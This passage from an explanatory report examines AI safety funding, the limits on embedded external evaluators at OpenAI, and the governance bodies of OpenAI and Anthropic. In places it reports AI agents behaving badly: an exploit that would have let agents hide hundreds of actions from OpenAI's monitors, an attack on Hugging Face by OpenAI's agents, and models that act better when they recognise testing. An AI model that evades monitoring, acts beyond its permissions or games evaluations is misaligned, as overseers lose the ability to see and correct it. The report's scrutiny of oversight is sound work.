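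The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Even allowing for rounding, this leaves less than $1 million for all other grants, so the Foundation can't have funded much safety research that year.

The OpenAI Foundation made much larger promises in 2026. Taylor (2026), the Foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. This would include the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The resilience programme covers what the Foundation calls AI model safety, which includes independent testing, industry standards and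 foundational research.

In June, the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme. He listed four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. He did not say how much each would get. An equal quarter for model safety would be about $32 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project, while a twentieth would be $6.5 million, less than OpenAI's own gift to that fund.

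Zaremba promised to announce the grants soon. In early October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his June essay as the latest news on AI resilience. The foundation had disclosed more about its life sciences funding. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some of the projects, including one that will help to predict how drugs spread through the body.

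By December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It had therefore reached Taylor's figure early, at least in commitments. The Foundation's public figures show that it has promised some money for safety research and has much more to give, but these totals cover every programme, so they don't show how much it has paid safety researchers.

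### How large the sums are

A sum that is tiny for a frontier AI developer can make a big difference to outside research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's £27 million fund. The company reported more than $20 billion in annualised revenue for 2025, and the gift is about 0.04 per cent of $20 billion.

OpenAI spends much more than it earns. It was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Although that gives OpenAI a reason to be careful with gifts, at that rate it burned the equivalent of the Alignment Project's entire funding about every seven hours.

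These comparisons leave out what OpenAI spends on safety research by its own staff, which it doesn't publish. They also don't show that outside researchers could use vastly more money. An economist who studies incentives mainly needs time and a few colleagues, and £450,000 covers much of that, but a lab that wants to train its own large models needs far more. Still, the Alignment Project received over 800 applications for 60 grants, so it probably had more good proposals than it could fund.

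Companies, charities and governments often fund the same programme. The Alignment Project lists 16 funders, including AI companies, charities, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. OpenAI provided nearly half of the £12 million that the fund added between its launch and February 2026. The institute has not published how much each of the other funders gave, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the total is public money.

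| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (four companies and philanthropic donors) | More than $10 million since 2023 | Safety and security of frontier models |
| Alignment Project (governments, companies and charities) | £27 million, awarded in one round | Alignment research |
| OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project | £5.6 million | Alignment research |
| Google DeepMind and partners | Up to $10 million in 2026 | Multi-agent safety |
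| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million over five years | Security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million, not final in June 2026 | Biology, cyber, model safety and young people |

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) is a traditional charity whose money doesn't come from AI. It plans to spend an average of $20 million a year, about twice what the AI Safety Fund announced in total. Only part of that will go to AI, and much of that share will pay for policy work and for defending power grids and hospitals. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it is legally a charity but its wealth consists of shares in an AI company.

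The same is true of giving by Anthropic's founders and staff, which may become one of the largest sources of money for safety nonprofits. Anthropic reported about $2.1 billion in expenses for matching its employees' donations in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Washington Jewish Week editorial *The Promise of Billions*. That is about 280 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. But the figure covers donations to all kinds of causes, and the editorial gives no separate amount for AI safety.

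### What keeps a programme going

An endowment is money that a charity invests so that it can spend the returns. If Alder gave a safety institute $100 million and the institute spent 4 per cent a year, it would have $4 million annually for as long as its investment returns covered the spending. An endowment is the strongest protection a funder can give, because no later chief executive of Alder could cut that budget. It is also the most expensive, since Alder could pay the institute $4 million a year from its ordinary budget for five years with only $20 million.

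The OpenAI Foundation has the wealth for an endowment, but nearly everything it owns depends on the value of one company. If OpenAI's shares fell by half, the Foundation would have much less to give just when OpenAI might be cutting its own research. Its trustees can also spend the money on disease instead of safety. Because it is not a private foundation, it is not covered by the American rule that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion.

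Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could come to fund outside safety research. The fund is a limited liability company, which gives it more freedom in what it supports than a traditional charitable foundation has. Anthropic's founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their holdings, but Washington Jewish Week describes those pledges as revocable and legally unenforceable, so a safety institute can't rely on them to hire researchers.

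A multi-year contract is cheaper than an endowment and protects a project until a fixed date, but how well it does so depends on the payment terms. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their milestones, according to the institute's *Grants*. This protects taxpayers if a project fails, but a small nonprofit has to pay its staff for the first month before it gets any money, and a delayed experiment can delay payroll. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

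Having several donors protects a programme if one of them loses interest. If each donor has a 25 per cent chance of stopping in a given year, a programme with one donor has a 25 per cent chance of losing all its funding. With four donors who decide independently, that chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. Both programmes lose a quarter of their money on average, but when one donor stops, the programme with four can keep its staff and cut some projects, whereas the programme with one may have to close.

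AI companies don't make funding decisions independently. A fall in AI share prices would hit several of them at once, so a fund backed by four AI companies is less secure than a fund backed by one company, one charity and two governments. The Alignment Project has that broader mix, but it still missed its planned second round despite having 16 donors, because the institute had committed their money and would have had to ask them all for more.

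An outside administrator protects a programme from reorganisations at the company funding it. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, the Fast Grants lost the people who had created them. A similar closure at one of the AI Safety Fund's donors would not have stopped Meridian from awarding grants with money it already had. But Meridian itself closed, so the fund needed a new administrator. The Forum could take over quickly because it knew the fund and its donors, though a second independent administrator would have been closer to the original arrangement.

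A yearly budget decision gives a programme the least protection, because the company weighs its funding against other spending every year. Superalignment had even less protection, because its compute depended on a quarterly budget. If the Fast Grants used ordinary one-year agreements, a graduate student with a $150,000 fellowship had more secure compute funding in spring 2024 than the team that created the fellowship.

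## How independent company-funded research is

Researchers with secure funding can still depend on a company in other ways. Their independence consists of five separate powers, and a company can hold some of them without holding the rest:

1. Choosing the question that the research will answer.
2. Choosing the recipient, meaning who does the work.
3. Obtaining access to the models, data and staff that the work requires.
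4. Publishing the results without the company's approval.
5. Surviving the loss of the funder.

LawZero, a nonprofit building an AI system with a built-in checker, gets company money through the UK's Alignment Project. LawZero proposed the work and outside reviewers selected it, so the companies controlled neither step. But its grant will run out, and the fund has not opened a second round. Transluce, one of the four groups assessing OpenAI from the inside, takes no payment from the company, so it would lose no income if the arrangement ended. However, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides what they may see and can ask for redactions.

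An endowment protects a budget better than any other kind of gift, but it guarantees only the fifth power. If Alder AI, the hypothetical company, endowed a laboratory and let it study unreleased models under a contract requiring Alder's approval of every paper, Alder could still keep an embarrassing result private by withholding approval.

### What sponsorship does to research

The best evidence that company money affects research comes from medicine, where manufacturers have long paid for trials of their own products. The systematic review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with independent ones. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.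 If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The sponsor's influence may therefore come before or after the trial, through the choice of what to compare and what to publish. A company that tests its new painkiller against a weak dose of an old one can run the trial honestly and still get a favourable result. Some of the gap could also arise without any bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

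AI safety research may not be biased in the same direction, because an AI company can benefit from an alarming result. The finding that OpenAI's o3 model outscored expert virologists was a warning about biological risk, but it also made the model look impressive. A bias in the choice of questions seems more likely. Alder could pay for ten studies of how future AI systems might deceive their makers and none of how its current chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Even if all ten were honest, readers would get a lopsided picture of the risks.

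Academics who might correct companies' research often have company funding themselves. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding sources they could identify, 48 (58 per cent) had received money from a large technology company. Of 33 who worked on AI ethics, 32 had a financial tie to such a company, counting past jobs and internships.

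These figures show how widespread the ties are, but the study didn't test whether funded academics reached different conclusions. It also counted a student fellowship from 15 years ago the same as a large current grant. The share would be 36 per cent if none of the 52 missing people had taken company money, and 74 per cent if all of them had. Even at the lower figure, a government would find it hard to assemble a panel of AI experts from these universities without including several whom the industry had paid.

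### Reasons to take the money

Some safety research is impossible without a company's cooperation. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Outsiders with ordinary accounts could hardly have found it, because the monitoring system runs inside the company. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the two nonprofits had not verified this.

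Companies can also give up influence by letting others choose the recipients, as OpenAI did with its gift to the Alignment Project. This protection is weaker over several rounds of funding, because administrators who hope a donor will give again may avoid projects that would embarrass it, even if the donor never asks them to.

A researcher who refuses a company's grant may not find another funder. Suppose a professor turns down a $300,000 grant from Alder for studying why coding agents hide their mistakes. She gives up little if a charity would fund the work instead, but if nobody else would, the public loses a study it could have read with some caution.

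The caution readers need depends on the kind of result. If the professor builds a tool that detects hidden mistakes, other researchers can run it and see whether it works, whoever paid for it. But if she reports that Alder's next model is safe to release, most readers have to trust her because they can't repeat her tests. Company money does the most damage to this second kind of research, which also most needs the company's help.

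### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute was set up in 1980 to deal with a similar problem in US air pollution research. It gets about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the other half from makers of cars and engines. The EPA regulates exhaust fumes and the manufacturers have to pay for cleaner engines, so each side needs research that the other will accept.

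An independent board governs the institute, and a committee of scientists, not the funders, selects the research. Another committee, which has no part in the selection, reviews the finished work and publishes its own commentary alongside it. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit its funders, and it doesn't recommend policies.

This design passed a hard test in the late 1990s. In 1993, researchers at Harvard had reported that the death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26 per cent higher than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on that study and a larger one when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the raw data, which contained confidential information about the participants. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, which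 car makers helped to pay for. Daniel Krewski and colleagues published the results in 2000. They largely confirmed both studies, with a figure of 28 per cent for the six cities, and so strengthened the case for regulating car makers.

The institute's weak point is that it would lose about half of its core budget if either side stopped paying. Otherwise, the design would be fairly easy to copy. AI developers could together pay half and a government the other half, with one committee choosing the projects and another reviewing the results.

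An AI version would still need developers' permission to study unreleased models, however well its committees worked. Pollution researchers, by contrast, can put a monitor beside a road, or buy a car and test its exhaust, without asking the manufacturer.

### Permission to test

Outside testers depend on companies even for models that are already on sale. Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service forbid much of what a safety tester has to do, such as trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. A researcher who gets past a filter can lose her account or face legal action, as a criminal might. Some companies had access programmes for researchers, but they chose who could join, so they could favour people unlikely to criticise them.

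Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts from suspension, which could interrupt their research even if the company never sued. It could do this, for example, by letting universities vet researchers or by offering an independent appeal.

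Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though the exact scope remained unclear. Developers have also offered rewards, known as bounties, for finding flaws. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who could get past its newest safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its protections against biological misuse. Bounties pay outsiders for useful work, but the company sets the target and picks the testers. OpenAI also required its testers to sign non-disclosure agreements.

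Testers of unreleased models have to accept stricter terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from its contracts. Testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and had to keep the contract terms and the results of tests on unreleased models confidential. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

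Under these terms, OpenAI kept the fourth power even when a tester had turned down its money. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. A communications team is responsible for the company's public image, so its review may go beyond the trade secrets a lawyer might check for.

Even a government can lack the access it needs to test a company's safeguards. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks (ways around them) that it had verified. The institute couldn't confirm this, even with public money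 and skilled staff.

### The pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR quotes him as promising "employee-like access". Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had recently alarmed the field.

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, as in the Hugging Face attack. A model's safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester can't judge these from the model alone. Finally, a model may recognise that it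 is being tested and behave better than usual.

The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material to read in that time that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for the assessors' work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal in computer security, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. Security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway. Without a deadline, a company could delay an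 awkward finding by taking a long time to fix the problem.

### What the four assessors agreed to

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give the four assessors different tasks:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Agreed models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
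| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, after OpenAI requests redactions |
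| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom to choose what it studies because, under the terms quoted by thezvi, it can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on the two organisations agreeing what it will cover.

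Goodfire's task looks least like an audit. thezvi compares it to contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. But its work mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is a different job from reporting to the public on whether those models are safe.

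OpenAI mostly controls Apollo's access to its information and staff. It can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest which employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee OpenAI hasn't selected approaches the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. Under that rule, an engineer is unlikely to tell an assessor about a problem in confidence.

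What employees say is also hard to publish. Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The biggest improvement on earlier terms is the right of outside evaluators to describe the limits on their work. In the July and August review of OpenAI's monitors, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times. By contrast, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the new agreement.

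Suppose assessors run ten tests on Alder's models and four find serious problems, but Alder blocks three of those four results. Readers see one bad result out of seven and conclude that about 14 per cent of the tests went badly, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If the assessors are allowed to say that Alder blocked three results, readers can work out that the figure is between 10 and 40 per cent. They still don't know what went wrong, but they can ask about the blocked results.

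Transluce has a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish the results, which is the strictest limit on their work. They will give their complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes over access or redactions to it.

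### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The agreements don't provide employee-like access in any ordinary sense. Transluce says so itself, which is good evidence because it needs OpenAI's cooperation and so has little reason to annoy the company. Employees may not see everything at OpenAI either, but they can read its Slack messages and talk to one another freely. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

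As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning whether someone at OpenAI had skipped a required review.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. ITPro quotes the company as saying that assessors get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and discussions with the engineers responsible, and that this will help them find failures it had not anticipated. OpenAI also says the work supports its commitments under a White House accord. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which can explain why OpenAI vets assessors and supplies their devices. That worry is a weaker reason for restricting conversations with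 staff, because assessors already have to keep what they learn confidential.

A dispute with Apollo followed within three weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a brief report in a small outlet, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had announced that it would also study safety tests and models used inside OpenAI. The two accounts may be compatible, because the terms divide the work into two stages and the first focuses on training. But if OpenAI never widens access, Apollo will be able to answer little more than the first of its four questions.

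Anthropic made the same pledge, and the closest comparison there is METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The study lasted nearly twice as long as Transluce's pilot will and addressed a broader question than any OpenAI has given its four assessors. But Anthropic's redactions left readers with much the same difficulty in checking the answer. The study also didn't test whether Anthropic's models try to evade control, the question Apollo hopes to answer at OpenAI.

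OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. They have not settled the details, and OpenAI can still decide how much of this Transluce will see.

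## Boards, trusts and foundations with power over safety

OpenAI and Anthropic each created a body so that people with no stake in the company's profits could intervene if executives neglected safety. OpenAI's is a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It ranks above the company's executives, who can overrule everyone else involved in a safety review. Transluce, one of the groups assessing OpenAI from the inside, can take disputes with the company to this committee. Anthropic's is a trust that elects some of the company's directors.

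A governing body needs four things to protect safety work. It needs a duty to do so, or its members may side with investors. It needs information about what the company is building and what the tests found. It needs the power to act, for example by stopping a release or replacing the chief executive. Finally, both the body and the company must be able to carry on after the body makes a decision that staff and investors hate.

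A body can have formal power over safety and still have little effect. Suppose Alder AI, a hypothetical company, has a safety committee that can stop any launch. If the committee learns of launches from the news, it is too late to stop them. If the chief executive replaces the committee's members a week after they stop a launch, they can use their power only once.

### Public benefit corporations

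OpenAI and Anthropic are for-profit companies incorporated in Delaware as public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

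In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect public debate.

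The duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Shareholders can sue over the balance, but the public can't. To sue, shareholders need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and closed that day worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that price, 2 per cent would cost about $26 billion, so the $2 million threshold for listed companies makes it far easier for a shareholder to sue. But a shareholder who sues may well want more profit rather than more safety.

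Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the legal form of a public benefit corporation is not enough, because it allows directors to balance the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. There is little relevant experience to go on, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and don't sell anything that could cause a catastrophe.

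### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit business, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

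In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. The directors told almost nobody about their plan because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

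OpenAI has published a different explanation, based on a review of the dismissal that its new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The full review is not public. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

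OpenAI's 2023 board had a clear duty to the nonprofit's mission and clear power to dismiss the chief executive, but if Toner is right, it was badly informed. After it dismissed Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, who held valuable shares, all pressed for Altman's return. He returned five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley resigned, Sutskever also left the board, and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

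The directors' secrecy made the dismissal possible but hard to defend. They gave no examples of what Altman had done, so employees had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. Toner later said that staff had come to believe OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

### The restructuring of October 2025

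Altman's dismissal and return led OpenAI to start changing its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors also wanted a change, and the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

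OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, investigated. OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it was meeting its legal obligations and rejected its critics' legal arguments. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

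The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company. Microsoft received 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest. Gioino writes that the Foundation gave up 74 per cent of its control, but this confuses ownership with control. The Foundation's control comes from special shares called Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the rights that go with them:

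- The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell itself.
- It also needs approval to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.

The memorandum doesn't describe the Foundation's power to remove directors as "sole". Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director too, though they could not choose the replacement.

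The agreement also gives the company's directors a stricter duty than public benefit corporation law does. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders or the interests of anyone else. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls this a critical requirement and notes that it covers everything the safety committee does. Outside the committee's work, someone has to decide whether a matter counts as safety. If Alder's directors brought a launch forward by a month, they might call it a commercial decision even though it cut the time for testing.

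The mission leaves directors a lot of discretion. Until its tax return for 2024, OpenAI described its mission in these filings as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The new wording is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues that without an explicit reference to safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says the new words serve the same goal. The separate rule on safety decisions partly answers Ebrahim, since it mentions safety explicitly. But a director who sincerely believed that a faster release would benefit humanity could vote for it and still be considering only the mission.

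### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee what the California memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The internal Safety Advisory Group has much less power because it can only make recommendations.

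Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the restructuring took effect. The chair can't be one of the company's directors, but may attend all their meetings and is entitled to the information they receive. This access would have helped the directors of 2023, but it won't reveal anything that executives also withhold from the company's board. Transluce's complete findings should give the committee a source that doesn't depend on what executives choose to report.

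The committee's independence depends on the rest of the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The others can sit on both boards and may then have to review decisions they helped to make. OpenAI had a year to appoint the second director. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment head who warned of a loss of control, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He would meet the requirement if he isn't also a director of the company.

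Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The training may help them notice conflicts of interest, but it doesn't remove them.

The attorneys general can now monitor this more closely. California's attorney general can meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior staff every quarter. He is entitled to at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without his written consent, and either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco.

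But the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto over these changes. The Foundation's board could vote to weaken its own safety committee after giving him notice, and he would then have to object or find grounds to sue. The protection he provides therefore depends on his willingness to challenge one of California's most valuable companies. The memorandum also records OpenAI's commitments to keep its headquarters and create jobs in California, which might make a future attorney general more reluctant to challenge it.

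Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, since the nonprofit's board did confront the business. But the board lost, which gives later directors a reason not to try again. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also saw many ways the company could end up controlling the nonprofit that nominally controls it.

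### What happened in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The safety committee may have used its power in either case, but OpenAI didn't say who made the August decision, and it is also unclear who made the September one. The committee might have ordered both steps, approved executives' proposals, or only received a report.

Even a complete list of the committee's formal orders would be hard to interpret. The committee might issue no orders because executives withdraw any model they expect it to block, or because they know it will never block anything. In the first case, the committee still changes the outcome. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to see what the committee asked for before each release and whether the plan changed afterwards. OpenAI could publish this for past releases without revealing much of commercial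 value.

Musk's lawsuit did not undo the restructuring. When the attorneys general allowed it, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to keep fighting and said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, and the Foundation remains in control. The verdict doesn't show whether the new safety powers work, because the case was about what OpenAI owed Musk and its founding purpose.

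### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect only a minority of the board, but this was to grow to a majority within four years. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

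The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This duty is weaker than the safety duty of OpenAI's directors because it allows the trustees to consider profit. It also isn't backed by any equivalent of the attorneys general. OpenAI had to negotiate with them because it began as a charity, while Anthropic has always been a for-profit company.

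Anthropic doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions. One suitable task, it says, is to make sure the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. The trustees can do this by choosing directors who care about such testing. They also advise the board and management, and Anthropic must notify them before certain actions that could significantly change the company. They have no right to halt a release, and they can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors to dismiss him or choose new directors who would.

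Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company. The first group included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, the researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader, was still chairing the Trust in October 2026.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He later stepped down to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, and Anthropic said the Trust would choose a successor in the normal way. His departure appears to have left three trustees: Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. None of them is a technical AI safety researcher. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading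 of the company's share-listing documents, describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

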